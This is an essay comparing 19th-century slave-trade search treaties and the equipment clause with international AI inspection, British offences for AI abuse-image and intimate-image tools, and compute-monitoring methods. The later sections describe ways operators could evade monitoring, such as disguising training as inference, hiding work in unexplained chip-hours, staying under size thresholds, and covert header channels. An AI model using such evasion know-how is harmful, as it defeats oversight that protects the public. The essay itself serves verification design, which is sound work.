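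In November 1833, HMS Snake captured the slave ship *Maria da Gloria* just outside Rio de Janeiro with more than 400 captives aboard, at least half of them young children. The British-Brazilian court in Rio declined the case because the ship was Portuguese, so the prize crew sailed for 46 days to Sierra Leone, and 78 captives had died by the time they arrived. The court in Sierra Leone found the capture unlawful and returned the ship, which set off across the Atlantic again in April 1834 with 240 of the captives, on their third crossing. Six months later the Foreign Office told its judges that the decision had been wrong. According to Martinez, it reasoned that the ship was Brazilian, whatever its flag and papers, because its owner lived in Rio.

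Haslam notes that such returns were unusual, but the courts still faced a dilemma. Paying an illegal trader for an unlawful capture rewarded the trade, while refusing to pay gave officers less reason to respect the treaty. The courts compromised by withholding compensation for the captives but still ordering their return. The government's own legal adviser thought this made no sense. He would have asked whether an owner who had broken the treaty could claim anything back at all.

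Drafters of an AI agreement could treat the legality of an inspection separately from the legality of what it finds. If inspectors entered a data centre without proper authority and found a banned model, the operator could receive damages for the entry while the model stayed shut down. But inspectors have less reason to stay within their powers if they can use evidence from unauthorised searches. A government that already suspects them of spying would probably refuse to sign on those terms.

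### What the mixed courts achieved

The courts heard more than 600 cases between 1819 and the 1860s and freed almost 80,000 people. More than 500 of the cases and about 65,000 of the people passed through Sierra Leone, where the navy was most active and the colonial government helped. In Havana and Rio the local authorities gave little support and the public was hostile. Martinez gives these outcomes:

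| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The 94% figure is weaker evidence of joint justice than it seems, because often only one country's judge heard the case. Many officials fell ill or died in Sierra Leone, and Britain replaced its own quickly while other governments left seats empty. The British-Brazilian court there decided 109 cases, 81 of them without a Brazilian judge. In the other 28, the two judges agreed 18 times and drew lots for an arbitrator ten times. All ten times, the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country, though arbitrators elsewhere occasionally sided with the other judge. So when the judges disagreed, the outcome was close to a coin toss. A government that wanted to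 protect its slavers could have saved about half of them by keeping its seats filled and telling its judge to vote for release.

The judges were also not independent in the modern sense. The Foreign Office told British judges when it thought a ruling was wrong, and once reprimanded them for not writing in black ink. Foreign judges took instructions too. Some were honest and hard-working, but the Portuguese judges at Luanda in 1844–45 were themselves notorious slave traders.

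The mixed courts also handled only 572 (35%) of the 1,635 slave ships that authorities condemned or treated as condemned between 1808 and 1867. The people freed could still have little freedom. Haslam describes the choices for those freed in Sierra Leone as an apprenticeship in the West Indies, service in the army, or a quarter of an acre to farm, and slavers recaptured some of them.

### Why states agreed to searches

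The Netherlands needed little persuading. Britain gave money or other benefits to most of the others. Spain turned down a loan of 10 million dollars in 1814 but accepted £400,000 in the 1817 treaty. Portugal, which depended on Britain for money and military support, received £300,000 and the cancellation of the remaining debt on a £600,000 loan. Brazil joined in 1826 in exchange for British recognition of its independence. France refused British offers of cash and a Caribbean island.

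Britain paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against the slave trade, but the payments did little to secure enforcement. The sums were far smaller than what the two countries stood to lose if the trade stopped, and Britain had agreed to them before seeing any results. For years afterwards, British diplomats reminded both governments that they had taken the money. An AI agreement that offers chips or access to models in return for inspection could instead deliver them in instalments, each after a satisfactory inspection.

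Britain also offered to let Spanish warships search British merchant ships on the same terms. In practice, though, the British navy made the vast majority of the captures. Several governments suspected that Britain was using a humanitarian cause to dominate maritime trade. This was understandable, because a boarding officer can delay a competitor's ship and read its papers. The certificate that the officer had to sign, the short list of authorised ships and the damages all helped to ease this suspicion.

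Britain had the most ships to carry out searches and, after 1807, few slave ships of its own to lose. With AI, the countries that own the most computers would have the most to show to foreign inspectors. A country with hardly any could demand strict inspection because it would have little of its own to open.

### Why the United States and France refused mixed courts

British searches of American ships had helped cause the War of 1812, so the United States disliked the idea of letting Britain search its ships from the start. President James Monroe objected that the mixed courts were incompatible with the Constitution. He also said that a mutual right of search for an offence that was not piracy was "repugnant to the feelings of the nation". He proposed instead to call the slave trade piracy, which would permit searches, and to have each country try its own traders. Britain agreed to a treaty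 along these lines in 1824, but the Senate added conditions that Britain would not accept.

Naval officers came closer to a solution than diplomats did. In 1840 the British and American commanders off West Africa agreed to patrol together and to hand over any slavers they caught from the other's country. The American government disavowed the agreement the following year, so slavers could still use the American flag to evade capture.

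France accepted a right of search in 1831 but insisted that French courts try French ships. This worked reasonably well, and few slavers used the French flag afterwards, even after France withdrew the right in 1845 under domestic pressure and promised to send its own warships instead. So a joint court was not essential where a country was willing to condemn its own ships. Spain, Portugal and Brazil were harder cases because their authorities were often unwilling to do this.

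The United States changed its mind during its civil war. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*, the Lincoln administration feared that Britain would side with the Confederacy to regain its cotton supply, and accepted the treaty as part of its effort to keep peace with Britain. The Senate approved it unanimously, including the mixed courts. The judges were paid until 1870 but never heard a case. Martinez treats the treaty as a success because slavers lost the last flag that protected them and the Cuban authorities began to act. But the war and the abolition of American slavery came at the same time, so it is uncertain how much the treaty contributed.

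In 1818 Russia made a more ambitious proposal for a neutral international body with its own judges and a fleet that could search ships under any flag. The body was never created. Britain doubted that anything so new and complicated could work, and kept signing treaties with one country at a time.

### What an AI inspection agreement would need

Several recent reports work out how governments might check each other's AI activity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that inspectors have to check both that a state's declared computers are doing what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones.

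Inspection starts with a list of sites and chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think physical inspection could begin at once if inspectors had access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The report recommends tracking chips from the factory to find undeclared ones, because a hidden building may be hard to spot. This is plausible because one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The brief also describes a reporting system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run. The company supplying the computing power would check for that notice before giving them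 access.

Routine visits are enough for counting chips, which are difficult to remove while a camera is recording. They are much less useful for checking workloads, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can stop a banned job before they arrive. An agreement would therefore need either some visits at short notice or records that the operator cannot rewrite. It would also have to settle what happens when an operator refuses entry. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming, as in nuclear non-proliferation, that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. Without that presumption, a violator would do better to refuse entry than to let inspectors find the evidence.

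Secrecy is probably the hardest part. An inspector with enough access to check a model may also be able to steal it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. One proposal is for rival states to build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each side would inspect the checking program beforehand, run it there on the confidential model, and see only the result. Scher and Thiergart would also use such a place to re-run samples of declared work, but they say it would be hard to provide the trusted computers this requires.

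The slave trade treaties protected military secrets by exempting naval ships from search. This did little harm, because navies were not carrying slaves. Exempting military data centres would do far more harm, because a banned model runs just as well on an army's chips. The rule for convoys is a better precedent. If a suspected merchant ship was sailing under another navy's escort, the searching officer had to tell the escort's commander, and the two went aboard together. Inspectors could similarly enter a sensitive site with officers of the host state, who would keep them away from unrelated work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also recommends keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make inspections easier to accept.

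States would also need somebody to settle disputes. Two national judges, with a lot drawn when they disagree, would always reach a decision, but the Brazilian cases suggest it would often be arbitrary. A third judge from a country both sides accept would be better, if they could find one. Where a monitoring device can also shut chips down, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. This guards against abuse, but it could give the accused state or its allies a veto.

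Compensation could follow the old daily tariff. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip per hour, an inspection that stops 10,000 chips for a day costs the operator 480,000 dollars. With a fixed rate, inspectors would know in advance what a mistake would cost, and operators would have less to argue about. As under the old rule about misleading the captor, an operator whose false records prompted the inspection would get nothing.

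How soon any of this could work depends on what the agreement covers. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, though they concede that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. These reports broadly agree, but their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because their authors overlap. Scher also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's, and Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all joined the expert roundtable for the UN brief.

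### What governments have agreed so far

No published treaty yet gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's AI data centres. The audits and reporting duties in EU, US and Chinese laws and initiatives are domestic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers' self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The list does not include a right of inspection. "Independent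 checks" might come to include one, but the phrase could equally mean an audit by a firm that the developer chooses and pays.

At this stage the compact resembles the European powers' declaration against the slave trade, made at Vienna in February 1815. The declaration strongly condemned the trade but set no date for ending it and gave nobody the power to search ships. The first search treaties followed two years later, after Britain had offered money and applied pressure to particular countries. Britain had banned its own slave trade in 1807, before seeking treaties, whereas Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

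### How well the comparison fits

Search treaties applied at sea, outside every country's territory, and the 1862 treaty barred searches in the other side's ports and territorial waters. Data centres are on a country's territory, so inspecting them requires the kind of access that treaty excluded. Arms control is a closer precedent. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to verify missiles.

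Grounds for suspicion are also much scarcer for data centres than they were for slave ships. A naval officer could judge a ship by its course, build, papers and sometimes its smell, then board it and check the hold. A data centre running a banned model looks the same, inside and out, as one forecasting the weather. Grounds for a search would have to come from an employee, a spy, a customer's records or a discrepancy in the count of chips. Routine inspection of every declared site is therefore a better approach than searching on suspicion. It also offends national pride less, because a routine visit does not imply wrongdoing.

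The current proposals would still miss most breaches of the EU's bans. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users, but none of the EU's nine prohibitions depends on size. Software that scores call-centre workers for irritation needs far fewer than a thousand chips, as does a small business selling sexual images. Such a scheme might cover an organisation that trains a large banned model on rented chips abroad. An organisation could stay below the threshold if it only runs a finished model, or if it spreads its training over enough small sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to cover fairly small data centres too.

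States can't inspect homes the way they inspected ships. A naval lieutenant could lawfully stop twenty ships to find one slaver, because each was a commercial vessel in waters known for the trade and an honest master lost only a few hours. In most democracies, police can't lawfully search twenty homes to find one person making illegal pictures with AI. They generally need a court's permission and evidence about a particular person or address. Owning a graphics card isn't enough evidence, because millions of people have one for playing games.

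## Punishing possession of equipment when the act cannot be seen

Under the first search treaties, a naval officer who boarded a slave ship could detain it only if captives were on board. Erpelding, in *Evidence Requirements before 19th Century Anti-Slave Trade Jurisdictions*, finds this rule in the treaties that Spain and Portugal signed in 1817 and the Netherlands in 1818. A slaver could wait off the African coast for weeks while its agents ashore gathered captives. An officer who boarded it during that time had to let it go, even if he found shackles, planks for an extra deck and food for hundreds of people.

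Governments closed this gap in two stages. In late 1822 and early 1823, all three countries agreed that a court could also condemn a ship if captives had been aboard earlier in the same voyage. Crews could no longer save the ship by putting people ashore or overboard when a cruiser appeared, and courts accepted the stench of a recently emptied hold as initial evidence. A ship that had not yet loaded anyone was still safe until the equipment clause let courts condemn a ship for what it carried to hold and feed captives.

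The Netherlands accepted the first such clause in 1823. *The treaty of 1835* (2009) recounts that when the Spanish government asked in 1826 what else might help suppress the trade, George Canning, the British foreign secretary, suggested following the Dutch example. Spain did not sign until June 1835.

### The ten items

Britain put equipment clauses into almost all its later slave trade treaties with Western countries, and the list became largely standard. This is the version Portugal signed in 1842, with the likely use of each item on a slave ship:

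| Item on board | Use on a slave ship |
|---|---|
| Hatches with open gratings instead of the usual closed hatches | Letting air into a hold full of people |
| More partitions in the hold or on deck than lawful trade needs | Separating groups of captives |
| Spare planks fitted for laying a second deck | Adding another layer of people |
| Shackles, bolts or handcuffs | Restraint |
| More water than the crew needs | Drinking water for captives |
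| An extraordinary number of water casks or other containers for liquid | The same, with the casks filled later |
| More mess tubs than the crew needs | Feeding captives in groups |
| An unusually large boiler, one that could be enlarged, or more than one of ordinary size | Cooking for hundreds |
| An extraordinary quantity of rice, manioc flour, maize or other food, not listed as cargo | Food for captives |
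| More matting than the crew needs | Bedding |

Only the shackles and the planks for a slave deck are suspicious in themselves. Most of the other items are ordinary ship's stores in abnormal amounts. An officer could recognize the excess because a crew's needs are predictable. He knew roughly how much water twenty sailors needed, so he could count the casks and see that there were too many.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

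Any one of the ten items was enough for the court to presume that the ship was a slaver unless the owner or master proved otherwise. How much they had to prove varied by treaty. Under the 1841 treaty with Ecuador, reprinted in *Legislation on the slave trade*, they needed "satisfactory evidence" that the ship was on some lawful business when the navy stopped it. Under the Portuguese treaty, the evidence had to be "clear and incontestably satisfactory", and they also had to show that the items were needed for lawful purposes on that voyage. A master with a genuine cargo of cloth and an unexplained second boiler might keep his ship under the Ecuador treaty but would lose it under the Portuguese one.

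The drafters knew that some honest traders would look guilty. Palm oil, a major West African export, travelled in casks much like those used for water. An oil trader could therefore get a customs certificate before sailing, stating that the owners had given a financial guarantee that the extra casks were for lawful cargo. Extra food did not count against a ship if it was on the manifest, the official list of cargo. These documents let an honest trader clear himself in advance, which was much easier than persuading a court in Sierra Leone months later.

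An owner whose ship carried listed equipment also lost his claim to damages, though under the Ecuador treaty a court that released the ship could still grant him something for the delay. A condemned ship had to be broken up completely and sold in pieces, so that no slave trader could buy it back whole.

### What the clause achieved

Martinez counts at least 225 ships that the mixed courts condemned with no captives aboard. They made up about 40% of all the ships condemned, although the main slaving nations accepted the equipment clause only partway through the courts' existence. Traffic under the Spanish flag fell after 1835, but the clause was only part of the reason. Slavers also switched to Portuguese papers, and according to Hansard, Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, told the House of Lords in 1836 that the new treaty also extended the right of search to the whole African coast where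 the trade was likely.

In 1839 the courts began to condemn empty Brazilian ships as well, by reinterpreting Brazil's treaty, which had no equipment clause. The reinterpretation closed a loophole without another decade of negotiation, but a Brazilian owner could fairly complain that his government had never agreed to the rule under which he lost his ship.

Seizing an empty ship had the advantage that no captives had yet suffered the crossing, but it could be a weaker deterrent than seizing a full one. A trader who had already bought captives and had them waiting ashore could send another ship for them. In Shufeldt's example, the captives made up 59% of the outlay. If the trader keeps that investment when the ship is seized, the break-even capture rate rises from 79% to 90%. But the clause also let the navy seize ships during the voyage out and the weeks of waiting, which gave it much longer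 to catch each one and probably raised the capture rate.

Slavers adapted by leaving listed items behind, including water casks, and Gladstone's witness blamed the lack of casks for deaths from thirst. A list therefore works best when violators cannot do without the items on it. Listing the wrong item can make the crime crueller without making it less common.

The equipment clause worked as well as it did because an officer searching a ship could see the items, few lawful ships carried them in such amounts, and a slave ship needed most of them before it could take captives aboard. A similar rule for AI would have to meet the same conditions.

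### How many innocent people a test catches

It matters how many honest people own an item, because even a very accurate test can flag mostly innocent people when few owners are violators. Suppose 100,000 people own a program and one in 1,000 of them uses it illegally. A test that flags 99% of violators and 1% of everyone else would flag 99 of the 100 violators and 999 of the 99,900 innocent owners. Only 99 of the 1,098 people flagged, or about 9%, would be guilty.

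The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of violators among all holders before any test. The same test gives very different results for other groups of 100,000:

| Share of holders who are violators | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,950 | 950 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

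The navy had a favourable base rate because it patrolled coasts where slavers were relatively common. If one ship in twenty there was a slaver (an invented figure), an officer with a test this good would be right about five of every six ships he detained. On the Thames, where almost no ship was a slaver, most of the ships he detained would have belonged to honest merchants.

A presumption makes false flags more dangerous because the people flagged have to prove their innocence. Suppose that, in the earlier 1-in-1,000 case, nine in ten of the innocent people flagged can do so and every guilty person flagged is convicted. About 100 innocent people are then convicted alongside 99 guilty ones, so about half of those convicted are innocent.

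It is hard to know how often the equipment rule caught honest shipowners. The five mixed courts released only 56 of the 623 ships in Martinez's figures, but that number may understate how many honest ships the navy stopped. Doubtful cases went against the owner under the presumption, so some honest owners may be among the condemned.

### Candidates for AI

AI chips are the most visible candidate, and large-scale AI can't do without them. They are also the least specific, because graphics cards are as common as gaming computers and a data centre's chips can serve a bank one day and a banned model the next. Quantity might still be informative, as it was with water on suspected slave ships. Finding 5,000 AI chips at a dental practice would be suspicious, but it would suggest undeclared computing rather than a banned use. A presumption could therefore support a duty to register large clusters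 of chips, much as food on a ship was innocent only if it was listed on the manifest. It could not show that anyone had broken one of the EU's nine bans.

General-purpose models have the same problem. An open-weight image model can produce illegal pictures after some retraining, but it can also make book covers and birthday cards. If possessing such a model were an offence, very few of the people covered would be using it to make illegal pictures, and the law would in effect ban the technology.

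Models tuned for one banned purpose are much closer to shackles. Tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples, and the result can be a small add-on file that works only with the original model. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to hold a file tuned to produce child abuse images, apart from investigators, safety testers and websites that unknowingly host one uploaded by a user. The case is less clear for images of adults. A model tuned to draw nudes can be lawful, and so can one tuned on photographs of a particular woman, who may have asked for it. A man who combines the two to make nude images of his neighbour may have no file that is suspicious on its own.

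A tuned model also fails the visibility condition. Shackles are recognizable on sight, but a model file can have any name, and an investigator may have to run it or find its training examples to learn what it does. Police can do this after seizing a computer, but they need some other reason to seize it.

Purpose-built software is often easier to judge, because its menus and advertising show what it is for. An app with a button marked "undress" leaves little doubt about its purpose. Emotion-recognition software for call centres is harder to judge, since the EU allows the same product for medical or safety reasons. A rebuttable presumption could work rather well here. A regulator that found the software in a workplace would presume a banned use unless the employer produced records showing a medical or safety purpose. Employers keep such records anyway, few would be asked for them, and an employer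 penalised by mistake would be fined rather than imprisoned. The presumption would need new legislation, because Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not contain one.

Data sets vary the most. Possessing a collection of real child abuse images is already a crime in many countries, whatever the owner plans to train. At the other extreme, call centres record thousands of hours of speech for ordinary reasons, and nobody could infer from the recordings that an employer was scoring staff for irritation. A large collection of scraped faces falls between the two. Because a data set is needed only for training, a person who downloads a finished model never has to hold one, so a rule about data would reach the developer but miss most users.

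### Britain's two offences

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or for helping someone create them. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, which is broad enough to cover the weights of a tuned model, an add-on file or a purpose-built website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

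The prosecution does not have to show that anybody made an image, just as a slave ship could be condemned while empty. The offence is tougher than the equipment clause in one respect. Shackles were evidence that a ship was in the slave trade, which the owner could rebut, but under section 72 possession is itself the crime, so it is no defence that the owner never used the tool. However, the prosecution must first prove that someone made or adapted the tool for this purpose, so the owner of an ordinary image model has nothing to explain, unlike a shipowner found with 300 empty casks.

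An accused person can escape conviction by proving that he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was, or that someone sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for anyone preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The operator of a website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

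The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish offence is narrower because its definition of an abuse image excludes drawings and other non-photographic pictures, which the English definition includes. None of the three offences had come into force by late August 2026.

The other offence, in force since 29 June 2026, concerns sexual images of people made without their consent. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use, so a seller can't avoid liability by calling an undressing app a photo editor. It is a defence to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make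 images without consent. In October the Home Office issued police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

Merely possessing one of these tools is not an offence under section 99. Oddly, this means that a man who downloads a ready-made model to make nude pictures of his neighbour does not commit the offence, while one who retrains a model himself to do the same may, because he has adapted a tool. Making such a picture without her consent is a separate crime in English law.

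The EU's new ban has much the same scope, but it regulates the supply and use of AI systems and does not make possession an offence. A closer parallel is the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which requires member states to criminalise programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime. Prosecutors must prove that the holder intended the program to be used for such a crime, and the convention exempts authorised security testing. Countries may opt out of most of these provisions, including the one on possession, so the law differs between members.

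A possession offence still depends on somebody finding the tool. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power that would help at the border. Officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying digital abuse images can make them unlock their devices, and refusing is an offence. Inside the country, police are more likely to find a generator on a computer seized for another reason. The possession offence then lets them prosecute even if the owner has deleted every picture, much as the equipment clause let a court condemn a ship with no slaves aboard.

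The need for a possession offence is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse images online, reported finding more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). Part of the rise could come from better searching. The count also predates any enforcement of the offence, so it can't show whether the offence works.

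### Research, dual use and the burden of proof

Safety researchers have reason to object, because someone has to check whether a model can produce abuse images. The Act protects anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime, but the only bodies it names are the intelligence services and Ofcom, so a university, charity or AI company could not be sure that its testing was covered. The government's answer is that ministers can permit organisations to hold image generators for testing. This is reasonable for large, established bodies, but it may be less useful to an independent researcher whose findings would embarrass a company or a minister. An improvement, based on the palm oil certificate, would be to publish the conditions and give a permit to anyone who meets them.

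Developers of general tools worry about dual use, since the same technology serves lawful and unlawful ends. The words "made or adapted" remove most of this worry, because a tool's mere ability to produce illegal images should not be enough for an offence. Courts will have to decide borderline cases, such as a model that somebody tuned on lawful pornography and that also turns out to be good at producing illegal images. But protecting general tools also lets a careful violator keep only those tools, combine them when he wants a picture, and delete the result. A slaver had more trouble avoiding detection this way, because a slave deck took time to build and its planks were hard to hide.

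The objection about the burden of proof is more serious. Criminal law normally requires the prosecution to prove guilt, and it is hard to prove that you did not know what was in a file, particularly if it came in a download with a thousand others. Supporters can reply that the owner knows best how the file got there, as a shipowner knew best why he had two boilers. The prosecution must also prove what the tool is for before the owner has to offer a defence, so far fewer innocent people should need one than in the 1-in-1,000 example. English courts have sometimes read similar wording to require only that the accused produce some evidence for a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove.

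The shipowner's reply is weaker than it looks, though, because the presumption in the equipment clause applied only to the ship. An owner who failed to rebut it lost property, but punishing the crew required a separate trial. Legislators could similarly let authorities delete files or close services on the basis of a presumption, but require full proof of knowledge before imprisoning anyone. This would be fairer, but it would deter less than it did at sea, because the owner of a deleted model may have another copy.

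## What monitoring can show about a computer's work

A data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing, so evidence of their work has to come from records, instruments or the chips themselves.

Engineers have proposed many ways to get that evidence, and some of them work well. But "monitoring AI" can mean finding out three different things:

- whether somebody has a computer that they have not declared
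- whether a known computer is training a model or running a finished one
- whether a particular piece of inference is the forbidden kind

Most of the research is about detecting undeclared computers and distinguishing training from inference, which a treaty limiting very large training runs would need. But most of the EU's nine bans concern how people use a finished model. A regulator has to distinguish software that scores call-centre workers for irritation from software that transcribes what they say, though both run inference on recorded speech.

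### Records that cloud providers already hold

Companies that rent out AI chips already collect a fair amount of data about their customers' work, and using that data is the least intrusive kind of monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers collect each customer's name, number of chips, power use, hours of use and the traffic between machines. Some also record how heavily each chip's processor and memory are used.

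These records are often enough to tell whether a large job is training or inference. In training, thousands of chips run near full load for weeks and keep exchanging updates to the weights. The load from inference rises and falls with customers' requests. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that classifiers built on records from a computing centre at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues also think providers can estimate how much computation a job used. A provider would have to read the customer's files to check which model the customer ran or what data it ran on.

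A customer can hardly falsify the billing records, because the provider counts the hours itself. But each provider sees only its own customers, and an organisation that owns its machines has no provider.

### Reading a chip's power draw

An inspector may not trust the company that keeps the records, and an operator can fake a chip's own readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) therefore measured electric current with an external probe on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip. It recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training seems easiest to recognise by the step that adjusts the weights, which inference lacks.

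The experimenters also disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it only on the others, and it still caught at least 99% of the disguised training in three of the four cases.

An accuracy of 97% is a strong result for one chip in a laboratory, but it is less reassuring in a large building with many chips. If an inspector takes one reading from each of 1,000 chips, about 30 readings will be wrong. Repeating the readings helps if the errors are random, but much less if a lawful program resembles training, because it will resemble training every time.

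*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already produce, so it needs no extra probe. Its test set includes 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. The paper contrasts this approach with an earlier system that identified inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200% to 5,300% in overhead, far too much for continuous use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers cases where the inspector trusts neither the computer nor the chip. The inspector makes the chip do calculations and looks for delays, which suggest that other work is competing for it. This gives some idea of how heavily somebody is using the chip, but not what they are using it for.

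Even a perfect classifier would leave a gap in rules on training. Developers increasingly use finished models to write training examples for new ones, so a growing part of the work of training is itself inference, as Baker and colleagues point out.

Power use is also a clue to undeclared computers, because a large site draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, roughly what 300 gaming computers draw at full load. But a steel workshop can use that much too, so a high reading is mainly useful for deciding where to inspect.

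### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can ask the operator to explain what all of them did. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the operator's declared jobs account for 97% of them, the unexplained 3% is 7,200 chip-hours, the same as 300 chips running all day.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the ban. A training run that uses 5,000 chips for 90 days takes 10.8 million chip-hours. At 7,200 unexplained chip-hours a day, the operator would need 1,500 days, or about four years, to complete it. An inspector enforcing a limit on very large training runs could accept 3% unexplained time, provided that figure covers all the operator's sites together.

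For many banned uses, 300 chips are more than enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an H100-generation chip can produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, 300 chips produce about 52 billion tokens a day. A social scoring system that needed 1,000 tokens per person could then assess about 52 million people a day, more than the population of Spain.

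And 3% may be optimistic, because chip-hours are a rough measure of work. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed that a job really achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. One of their methods estimates the chip-hours that a declared job should have taken:

chip-hours explained = operations in the declared job / (top speed per hour × utilisation)

A job of 1.44 × 10²³ operations, run on chips with a top speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, needs 100,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 80,000 at 50%. If the inspector assumes 40% and the operator reaches 50%, the operator could have used 20,000 chip-hours for anything while the inspector believes they went to this job. If the inspector assumes 50%, an honest operator who manages only 40% will look suspicious for using 20,000 more chip-hours than expected. Baker and colleagues would assume high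 efficiency and offer inefficient operators technical help in reaching it.

The other methods start from measurements. An inspector can convert the electricity used into an estimate of operations, but the conversion depends on the type of arithmetic, the use of memory and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, for example, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The inspector can also compare the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. More precise measurements cost more money. A few ordinary electricity meters would be enough for a whole building, but measuring every data-centre chip would take millions of sensors.

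Counting chip-hours needs little new research, but judging what those hours were useful for needs more. Baker and colleagues concede that small deployments could fall within the margin of error and go unnoticed.

### Recording the traffic in and out

Cankaya and colleagues propose checking what a data centre sends and receives, without letting the inspector read it. The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The scheme has five steps:

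1. Every data cable between the site and the outside world runs through a gateway device.
2. The device rewrites the parts of each message's technical header that the sender could otherwise choose freely, and sends messages on to a fixed timetable. This removes most of the places where somebody could hide a second message.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and passes only these to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents themselves.
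4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching contents to a secure facility.
5. The facility re-runs the work on the declared model and checks that it gets the same output and the same hash.

The two sides do not need to trust the same processor. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them so that neither can choose the result.

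Sampling makes the scheme practical because the inspector has to check only some of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in 1,000, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance. With one in a million, the same number of checks gives a chance of about 0.3%, and reaching 96% would take 3.2 million checks. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a large hidden operation but can easily miss one that falsifies only a tiny share of the records.

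The storage looks manageable. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the inspector 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's hard drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, under 1% of the cost of such a site. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every token travels in its own message. Hashing longer stretches of tokens together would save a lot of space and stop the inspector from guessing short outputs by hashing likely candidates.

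Nobody has built the device, and the measurements so far come from a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, which makes the gap less alarming.

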